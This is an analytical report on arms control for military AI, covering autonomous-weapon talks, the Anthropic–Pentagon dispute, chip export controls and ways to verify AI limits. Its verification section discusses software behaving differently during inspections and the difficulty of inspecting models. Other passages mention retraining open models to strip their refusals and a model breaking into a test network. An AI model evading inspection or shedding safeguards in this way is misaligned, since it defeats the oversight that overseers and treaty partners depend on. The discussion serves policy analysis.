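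The studies disagree more deeply about whether rivals must trust each other. Wan and colleagues say that verified agreements require mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, argue that trust is unnecessary and that rivals need only believe the other side also benefits from the agreement. They note that the United States signed the INF Treaty although it had already caught the Soviet Union breaking earlier agreements, including by encrypting missile test data it had promised to share. This is good evidence that cheating need not end cooperation, but weaker evidence that political relations do not matter, because the first round of INF talks failed when relations were at their worst and the second succeeded under Gorbachev.

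Egel and Vaynman also qualify the idea that fewer parties are better. A two-sided deal suits a threat from one rival. When the danger could come from anywhere, as with the spread of nuclear weapons, they prefer an agreement with many members, provided most of them can comply without much sacrifice.

Most of these studies are better at explaining why governments reach an agreement than why they later abandon it. Coe and Vaynman attribute the end of the naval treaties to political changes in Germany and Japan, which are outside their model. The model also omits the beliefs within armed forces that Legro found so important in the Second World War. Egel and Vaynman think treaties would last longer if they included punishments short of withdrawal, such as the sanctions that the 2015 nuclear deal let the other parties restore if Iran broke its terms. But those sanctions could only punish Iran,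 and the United States was the first country to leave the deal.

Scharre and Lamberth attribute the collapse of the ABM Treaty and the INF Treaty, which had worked during the Cold War, to the spread of power among more countries. This fits the American withdrawals, since the United States cited North Korea and Iran when it left the ABM Treaty, and the INF Treaty did not bind China. It does not fit the withdrawals from the mine treaty. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left because of Russia, which had never joined the treaty and was already the main military threat in the region when they joined.

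## Autonomous weapons: deployment and negotiation, 2013–2026

Vaynman and Volpe count drones, from 2006 on, among the technologies for which arms control almost always fails, and many autonomous weapons are such drones with extra software. The parties to the CCW agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to draft an instrument on them by 2028, but did not agree on whether it would be legally binding. By November 2026, several armies were using AI to help choose targets, and some drones could complete an attack after losing contact with their operators.

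### What the talks are trying to restrict

Some weapons that select and attack targets on their own have been in service for decades. Since 1980 the US Navy has used the Phalanx, a gun that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area until it picks up a radar signal and then dives into the radar.

Other military AI does not fire weapons. Decision-support systems sort through intelligence and suggest targets, and people decide whether to attack. Some drones fall in between, with an operator choosing the target and software steering the last part of the flight.

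Any rule has to draw a line somewhere along this range. In 2013 the British group Article 36 proposed that attacks should remain under "meaningful human control". Many governments and campaigners took up the phrase, but its requirements are unclear. A person who approves every strike may have only seconds to do so and no way of knowing why the software suggested the target. A captain who switches on a Phalanx doesn't approve individual shots but arguably has more control, because the captain knows what sort of object it will fire at, where, and for how long.

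Having a person at the controls doesn't help much if that person trusts the machine. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The software had classified the plane as an incoming missile, and the soldiers had little time to question it.

Governments also prefer definitions that spare the weapons they want. American policy has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which can vary with the weapon and the situation. In 2018 China told the CCW that the weapons of concern had five features, including that nobody could stop them once they had started. Few armies would want a weapon like that, so a ban based on China's definition would restrict almost nothing.

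*Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (JURIST, 2026) reports that the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, want two narrower bans, one on weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and one on weapons that target people. The second ban would not cover the Phalanx or the Harpy, and "no machines that hunt people" is nearly the kind of simple rule that helped the ban on gas. It is less simple in practice, because a drone that attacks trucks also kills their drivers. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants the ban to apply to weapons that target people "by design or in practice", according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). That wording would cover such drones, but armies would have to predict whom each weapon would hit.

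### What armies are using

The war in Ukraine has given both sides a strong reason to automate. Small attack drones depend on a radio link, which the enemy can jam, often just as the drone approaches its target. Both armies have therefore fitted some drones with software that locks on to a target the operator has picked and steers the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated in 2025 that this could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Armies also avoid jamming without using autonomy, by controlling drones through long fibre-optic cables.

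It is less clear how often drones have chosen their own targets. A UN panel on the war in Libya reported in 2021 that one side had used weapons programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", as quoted in Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*. The panel did not establish that any of them had attacked a person in this mode. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* calls autonomous weapons "already a reality", which is compatible with the activists' account because the ICRC's definition is broad enough to include the Phalanx.

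Most of the present harm comes from drones with a human operator. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) cites a UN finding that drones caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan this year, and says that for now people still control such weapons, if only remotely. A treaty covering only fully autonomous weapons would leave the legal status of nearly all these attacks unchanged.

In Gaza the controversy has been about software that suggests targets. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call reported on a system called Lavender, citing interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. At that rate, about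 3,700 of the 37,000 would have been marked by mistake. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database that helped analysts compare sources. The officers' accounts are detailed and largely agree with each other, but outsiders have not been able to examine the system. If the accounts are accurate, Israel kept a person in the decision, but that person did little to review the system's choices.

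#### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli attack on Iran, a Tomahawk missile destroyed Shajareh Tayyebeh, an elementary school in Minab. According to the Iranian authorities, 168 people died, including more than 110 children. Wan and colleagues present the strike as a failure of military AI. Citing an investigation by Military Times, they write that the Maven Smart System, an AI platform made by the American company Palantir, had processed old data that still listed the school as part of a military compound.

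There is much better evidence that old data was to blame than that AI was. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces responsible, because officers had set the missile's coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officials told the newspaper that the error was probably human rather than caused by the new technology. They had an interest in protecting a system they relied on, but an out-of-date record would mislead an analyst with or without AI.

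Wan and colleagues also suggest that the speed of the campaign led people to defer to the software. That is plausible, since checking whether a building is still a barracks takes time and the United States was attacking a very large number of targets. But showing that this happened at Minab would require records of who reviewed the target and for how long. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have applied to the strike, because a Tomahawk flies to a target that people have chosen. A rule on how armies check targets suggested by software might have applied, but the CCW talks have concentrated on weapons.

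### Thirteen years of talks

In 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, called for a moratorium on what he termed lethal autonomous robots. Talks began after that. The CCW's parties held informal meetings from 2014 and set up a group of government experts, which first met in 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the law of war applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. At the 2021 review conference, the parties could not agree to start negotiations.

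In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC asked governments to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). That December the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, passed its first resolution on the weapons by 152 votes to 4, with American support. The resolution expressed concern and asked for a report, but set no limits on the weapons. The CCW's member states told their experts to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument it would be.

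Other governments tried voluntary rules. In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where the United States and China endorsed a general call to action. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed document, but China did not. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not.

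The United States issued its own political declaration in 2023, which more than fifty countries have endorsed. Those countries promised legal reviews, thorough testing, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Russia and China did not join. The first draft included a sentence stating that people should keep control of every step critical to using nuclear weapons, but the final version did not.

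The idea returned in a narrower form in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is one of the few limits on military AI that the two strongest AI powers have both accepted. It demanded little of either government, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision and neither offered the other a way to check compliance. The statement did not mention the systems that warn a president of an attack, although faulty software there could lead a human to order a nuclear strike.

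### The seventh review conference

The CCW holds a review conference every five years, so supporters of a treaty treated the one in November 2026 as their best chance. In September the expert group agreed on a set of elements for an instrument, but only after the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) quotes a senior diplomat who said the American position had hardened over the previous six months. Washington formally asked at least six governments to support its view of the text.

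In October Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol. They left the negotiators to decide what to prohibit. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower schedule of 15 days of talks in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

On 29 October a committee of the General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" covering these weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). An "instrument" does not have to be binding, though supporters cited the vote as evidence of demand for a treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that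 support a binding instrument. During the conference it recorded 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating one, which is still a large majority of the CCW's 128 parties.

A majority was not enough under the CCW's consensus rule. Russia delayed the opening by objecting to the agenda, and some formal meetings had to be cancelled. The United States proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines. The most detailed account of what followed is Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. It comes from a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies also describe a long night of argument over a few words. The mandate changed as follows:

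| When | What the experts would do |
|---|---|
| Seven-state proposal, October | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft in 2027 |
| Schialer's proposal, 23 October | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon, 20 November | Negotiate a "framework protocol", which would mostly specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
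| Saturday, about 3:30 a.m., later adopted | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By 2 a.m. the majority had already given up the promise of a binding protocol. According to Løvold, Russia then reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both terms were dropped. According to JURIST, the experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 and, when they finish drafting, will recommend either a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

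The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Løvold concluded that the conference had failed. There was some progress, because the experts may now write a whole instrument, while their old mandate covered only its elements. But Russia and the United States can still veto every line of the text and its legal status. A diplomat from a country that wants new laws told Reuters the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

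### Existing law, cheating and delay

The United States and Russia argue that the existing law of war is sufficient for autonomous weapons. It already requires commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. India and Turkey have supported this position. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, agrees with part of it. She told NPR that the commander remains accountable because nobody can hold a machine accountable. But a majority of the governments at the conference said this law was not written for automated targeting decisions.

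The law does leave a gap. It does not say how much a commander must know about a machine's likely behaviour before releasing it, or how large an area the machine may search. Each army can set its own standards, and a careless one will set them low. Land mines raised a similar problem, and many governments decided they needed a specific ban even though the general rule against indiscriminate attacks already applied to mines.

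Hinds also makes a moral argument that does not depend on gaps in the law. She says that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is wrong and is "not something that you can fix with better technology". Someone who accepts this would object even to a machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers, while someone who cares only about the number of civilians killed would want to see the machine's record before deciding. Much of the dispute over whether to ban or regulate these weapons comes from this difference.

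Opponents of a ban also say that only scrupulous governments would obey it. The mine treaty partly supports this argument, since it has had no obvious effect on how Russia fights. Cheating would also be easier than with mines, because an army could remove the need for an operator's approval with a software update. Armed groups are a further problem. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told NPR that individuals and criminals can buy or even build some autonomous weapons. She meant this as a reason to act quickly, but their availability also limits what a treaty between governments could achieve.

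A ban would still affect governments that care about the law, and their armies buy many of the world's weapons. Whether it would put them at a disadvantage depends on what it forbids. A ban on machines that target people would let them use automatic defences against missiles and drones, where speed matters most. The disadvantage would be greater in a war like Ukraine's, where an army short of soldiers might want machines that can attack infantry despite jamming.

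Supporters of a treaty reply that waiting will make restraint impossible. In a joint statement in August, the UN and the ICRC urged governments to set limits before the weapons "proliferated beyond control". Nunn, writing for the Lieber Institute, points out that people can map and clear a minefield, whereas automated targeting spreads through software, military doctrine and purchasing contracts, and would be much harder to remove. She proposes banning machines that select and attack people without meaningful human control, and requiring the rest to keep logs that investigators can examine.

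Restraint is still possible after a delay, since governments banned chemical weapons after decades of use. By then, however, most armies thought they could do without gas, whereas armies now increasingly want autonomy because jamming keeps giving them new reasons to use it. Delay therefore seems likely to make a ban harder to get, especially the parts that would restrict what Ukraine and Russia are learning to use.

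### A treaty among willing states

After the conference, Løvold wrote that governments serious about protecting people would have to look outside the CCW. Nunn had already suggested something similar, as had Wan and colleagues. A group of states could negotiate by majority vote and to a deadline, as others did in Oslo for cluster munitions. About 100 governments favour binding rules, so such a group would have enough members.

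The main weakness of a treaty on autonomous weapons would be the absence of the United States, Russia and Israel, which are developing these weapons and oppose binding rules on them. Wan and colleagues accept that a treaty would not immediately bind the largest military powers, but argue that standards tend to spread. The bans on mines and cluster munitions only partly support this argument, because the stigma restrained countries outside the treaties mainly while they had little need for the weapons.

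Campaigners would also find violations harder to prove. A mine leaves fragments and a characteristic wound, and a newly laid mine is itself a violation. A drone's wreckage may show that it could have attacked autonomously, but not whether it did. Even at Minab, where the United States had its own records, outsiders could not easily tell what the software had contributed.

A breakaway treaty could still give its members a common definition, bar them from exporting the banned weapons, and require American allies who joined to raise the question whenever they planned an operation with the United States. It would probably produce binding rules sooner than the CCW. Governments can also use both forums. In 1996 the CCW tightened its rules on mines, and a few months later Canada started separate negotiations on a full ban. If supporters wait for the experts to finish in 2028 and a single government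 then vetoes the result, they will have lost two years.

### Limits set by suppliers

Without binding rules, some of the limits on military AI have come from the companies that sell it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to design AI for weapons. Other companies took over the work, and the programme grew into the Maven system that American forces now use. Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

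Other suppliers have also had trouble restricting military use of their products. In April 2022 the Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine, but both armies kept buying its drones through other countries. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. According to the newspaper, the unit had already moved the data elsewhere.

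The most direct confrontation came in 2026, between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had signed a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and its models ran on the department's classified networks. In early 2026 the department demanded that AI companies allow "any lawful use" of their products. Anthropic refused to give up two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

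Anthropic and the department were closer on weapons than the publicity suggested. Anthropic did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle, but said its current models were not reliable enough to control them. The department said it had no plans to use the models for that purpose. They disagreed about who should decide. Defence officials argued that a private company should not be able to overrule the armed forces on a lawful operation. The objection is serious because voters can remove a government but not a company's managers. But if a government alone decides what is lawful and also opposes new international rules, few outside checks on its decisions remain.

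On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the defence department the same night. It accepted "any lawful use", but said the contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. The department writes its own policy, so this limit on autonomous weapons was weaker than the one Anthropic had wanted.

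Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal judge in California blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public statements. But on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. That ruling left Anthropic shut out of defence contracts, although other agencies could use its models.

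The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces used Claude in the attack on Iran within hours of Trump's order. The armed forces could not remove a model overnight once they had built it into their work, which gives a supplier some influence for a few months. Anthropic could refuse a use it objected to, but competitors were ready to replace it, so it could not stop the Defense Department from pursuing that use with another model.

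## Controls on chips and models, and whether AI limits could be checked, 2022–2026

The Defense Department could replace Anthropic because other American companies had similar models. A country that cannot get the chips to train or run such models has fewer alternatives. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to try to keep those chips from China. China never agreed to these controls, which restrict its civilian companies as well as its armed forces.

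### Why governments control chips

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power, which comes mainly from specialised chips. Data and algorithms can cross a border in seconds, and researchers can change jobs. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. TSMC manufactures nearly all of those designs in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the chips' finest features.

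Large training runs are also hard to hide. American and Chinese officials have both used 10²⁶ arithmetic operations as a threshold for the largest runs. A run of that size would take about 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips three months, if each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second. The chips and their cooling would draw around 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places AI data centers between missile silos and biotechnology plants in ease of verification. Outsiders can see the buildings and power lines, as they can see a silo, but the same chips may serve a commercial product one week and an intelligence agency the next.

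### US controls and their reversals

The Commerce Department's first rules, issued on 7 October 2022, covered chips and the equipment for making them. The department said China was using advanced computing to build weapons and speed up military decisions. Japan and the Netherlands restricted their own exports of chipmaking equipment the next year.

The rules restricted chips that combined high computing speed with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia kept the speed and slowed the links. Its A800, made for China, passed data to other chips at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 600 for the A100. Navies had done much the same after 1922, when they built cruisers up to the 10,000-ton limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had also slowed to fit the rules.

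| Date | US decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts fast chips with fast links | Nvidia sells China the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Drops the test for links, which catches both chips | Nvidia designs the much slower H20 |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Nvidia takes a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders |
| July–August 2025 | Allows H20 sales for 15% of the revenue | China discourages its companies from buying |
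| December 2025 | Agrees to allow the H200 for a 25% cut | The Commerce Department changes its rules in January 2026 |

The H200 performs more than six times as many operations a second as the H20. Supporters of selling it to China, including Nvidia, argued that Chinese developers would otherwise build their products around Chinese chips and American companies would permanently lose the market. They may be right, but their claim is hard to test because China had been trying to replace foreign chips for years before the controls. The US government also has a financial reason to keep approving sales, because it takes a quarter of the proceeds.

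### Smuggling and substitution

Chips can be counted, but that helps only if someone keeps track of them. A 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its middle estimate, 140,000 chips, would be enough for four simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of handling at least $160 million of smuggled H100s and H200s. Trump announced the same day that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

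Nvidia long denied that its most advanced chips were reaching China illegally. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). He said Nvidia had followed the export rules but could not control what happened later in the supply chain.

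Senators asked Huang about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. He had learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia tried to check its shipments, but computers often stay in their boxes at a data centre for weeks or months. "We got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes," he said, quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is investigating.

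The inspectors who went to Germany in 1920 had a similar problem, because nobody had counted the arsenal before it began to disperse. Congress is considering two bipartisan remedies for chips. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review chip sales as it reviews arms sales, and the Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to help verify their location.

A chip could show roughly where it is by answering coded messages from a computer whose position is known. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of that computer. A slow answer does not prove that the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy. The method would fail if someone extracted the chip's secret key and answered from elsewhere. It also would not detect a Chinese company renting chips that stay in a data centre abroad, a practice the 2022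 rules did not forbid.

China has made slower progress in replacing the chips. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies that Huawei had also obtained more than two million chip components from TSMC through another company. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the machine that only ASML sells, but it had not yet produced a working chip.

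The controls seem to have slowed China without stopping it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits them with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, but says Chinese rivals are finding ways to narrow the gap. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a Shanghai AI conference, also describes the shortage of compute as a real constraint, but one with workarounds. Neither can show how far China would have got with unlimited chips, and American companies were already ahead in 2022.

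### Controls on models

A US executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, a US company, withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

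Anthropic could comply because its customers use the models over the internet, while the models stay on servers that Anthropic controls. The government therefore needed only one company's cooperation. The episode shows that a state can halt a product quickly, but the public learned little about the danger that was supposed to justify the order or the test for lifting it.

China proposed its own controls on 16 October. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, and AsiaOne reports that the commerce ministry's aims include preventing misuse, such as software that writes and alters malicious code by itself. China would ban exports of such software and of models trained on data the state classes as "core", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026). Exports of the other listed technologies would need a licence. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through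 websites and apps, as long as nobody transferred the restricted technology. Public consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register listed transfers since the draft appeared, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, says they must do so until a final list takes effect.

A model would need a licence if it met any one of three tests: training with at least 10²⁶ operations, at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), or a place among the world's ten most capable models. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, applies these tests to existing models. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 would need a licence because it exceeds the parameter limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten. It still would not need a licence, because DeepSeek has published it and the draft exempts technology already in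 the public domain.

### What publishing a model does

An open-weight model's trained parameters are public, so anyone can copy and run it. The Chinese exemption therefore leaves the models that are easiest to copy outside the controls. An American rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the parameters of the most powerful closed models, but it also exempted open ones. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply.

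The exemption reflects a practical limit, since nobody could recall a published model any more than the NSA could recall EternalBlue. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, and its licence terms are hard to enforce. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Llama, a model from the American company Meta, to analyse intelligence. Meta's licence at the time forbade military use, but the company could do no more than object.

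A government can still act before a model is published. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account affiliated with Chinese state media, predicts that new open releases will get almost immediate approval, and says that DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered and released models. But requiring companies to register gives officials a chance to refuse. In July, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had discussed restricting foreign access to the country's best models. The heads of Chinese AI companies told Asia Society that they felt no pressure to stop publishing, though Asia Society thinks the policy may not last as long as they believe.

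Open models still need chips to run. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills the memory of about fifteen H200 chips. A small company can afford that many, so a chip shortage would not stop a determined user from running the model, though it would limit how many copies they could run.

### Four ways to check a limit

The American controls don't require China's consent, but limits that both countries accepted would need verification. Scharre and Lamberth suggest four approaches to verifying limits on military AI: inspecting software, limiting hardware that outsiders can see, regulating how machines behave, and restricting large-scale computing.

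**Inspecting software** comes closest to showing negotiators what they want to know, such as whether a drone can fire before an operator approves the target. Inspectors with access to the drone's code might confirm that it cannot, but the army could install different code an hour after they left. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short number calculated from the whole program, would reveal the change if inspectors could recheck it on every drone without warning. They would also have to trust that the drone's hardware was reporting the program it was actually running.

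Software can behave differently during an inspection even if nobody changes it afterwards. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during the tests. A trained model is harder to examine than a car's software because its behaviour depends on billions of parameters that an inspector cannot interpret simply by reading them.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares this with the inspections under the INF Treaty. Besides the X-ray scanner at Votkinsk, inspectors had detectors that could distinguish an SS-20 from an SS-25 by the neutrons the missile's warheads emitted. Trained experts on either side could check the readings against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, find no equivalent for AI, since methods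 for interpreting a model's internal workings do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

**Limiting visible hardware** avoids the software problem. A treaty could cap the number of large uncrewed aircraft, and satellites could count them on their airfields. Cold War negotiators took the same approach to warheads they could not see. A cap would work poorly for small attack drones, which Russia and Ukraine make by the million, often from civilian parts. It would also cover remotely controlled drones, so armies would have to give up weapons that nobody was trying to ban.

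**Watching behaviour** works for rules about where machines go and how they approach each other. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 that their warships would not simulate attacks on each other or manoeuvre dangerously at close range. Each captain could see whether the other was complying. A similar rule could keep armed drone boats a fixed distance from foreign warships. But an observer watching a machine move may not know whether a person or a program chose the movement, and may detect a forbidden attack only after it has killed people.

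**Monitoring data centres** has attracted the most interest as a check on advanced models. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set size. Data centres would keep records that nobody could alter undetected. A joint body would compare these records with each country's stock of chips and ask to visit if the figures did not match. The agreement would give each side warning of what the other was building, without capping anyone's models. Both might want that warning if neither expected a small lead to last.

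Monitors could miss a secret cluster, or a training run that a company had split among several sites. They might also detect a forbidden run only after someone had copied the finished model elsewhere, and Daley says detection that late "provides information, not a warning". They would have no reason to visit a workshop that loads a small, finished program onto a drone.

The transparency–security trade-off applies here too, because records of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how quickly a country could shift computing to military work. Daley thinks AI makes this problem worse by helping analysts draw conclusions from small pieces of data, including data collected years earlier. He therefore wants systems that reveal only whether a country is complying, and that let the inspected country check what information left the building. Researchers have tested ways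 of limiting such leaks in six narrow tasks, but not against a government trying to defeat them.

Governments would still have to make a political choice about how much certainty is enough. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a scientific measurement. Opponents of a ban later stressed that a country could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but the cavity would have been hard to dig in secret. Opponents of AI limits could likewise point to any conceivable way of hiding a run and call the whole agreement unverifiable.

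### When the same model needs fewer chips

Even perfect monitoring would lose its value if dangerous models no longer needed large runs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so a developer can reach the same level of ability with a sixth of the compute. If that rate continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would soon be much easier to hide:

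| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s for three months | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 30,000 | 40 MW |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,000 | 7 MW |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 830 | 1 MW |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 140 | 0.2 MW |

By the third year, the run would fit in an ordinary office building. Negotiators could lower the threshold each year, but it would soon cover university laboratories and thousands of harmless projects.

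The threshold of 10²⁶ is already too high to catch some of the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He also wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of the compute behind Claude had typically been too high. If outsiders cannot estimate compute accurately for a company in an open society, they would probably do worse with a secret military programme.

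China's draft might still cover such models through its test for the ten most capable. That test measures capability more directly, but officials would need rankings that developers could not manipulate. A dangerous model could also become exempt once ten more capable ones appeared.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers find more efficient methods by running many experiments, and a country short of chips can run fewer of them. It can copy published methods, but companies increasingly keep their best ones secret. Countries with more chips also benefit from efficient methods, so a country with ten times as many chips keeps much of its advantage. Algorithmic progress therefore does less damage to export controls, which are meant to keep a rival behind, than to a threshold meant to stop anyone from building a certain kind of model.

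Chips also limit how widely a country can use AI once it has a model. An army that wants to read every intercepted message needs far more computing than one that wants to analyse a few. But some military uses need little. Breaking into AISI's hardest test network with GPT-6.2 Astra typically cost $168, so ten thousand such attempts would cost about $1.7 million, which almost any government could pay. The software that guides a drone through the last seconds of its flight can run on a cheap processor inside the drone.

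### The nuclear analogy

Many proposals for controlling AI borrow from nuclear arms control. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues from the nuclear record that norms and institutions can slow the spread of a weapon that many states could build. He also argues that organised groups of experts can bring about agreements that governments would not have reached alone. In the 1960s, for example, American scientists argued to their own government and to Soviet colleagues that missile defences would feed the arms race, and the ABM Treaty followed.

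In his third lesson, Maas warns that he expects many military AI systems to have "normal accidents", a sociologist's term for failures that nobody can foresee because a system is so complex and its parts affect each other so fast. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet missile attack because a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers had a few minutes to check other sensors, which showed no attack. Maas concludes that promises of meaningful human control are largely inadequate, since a person in charge of a faster system may not have time for such checks.

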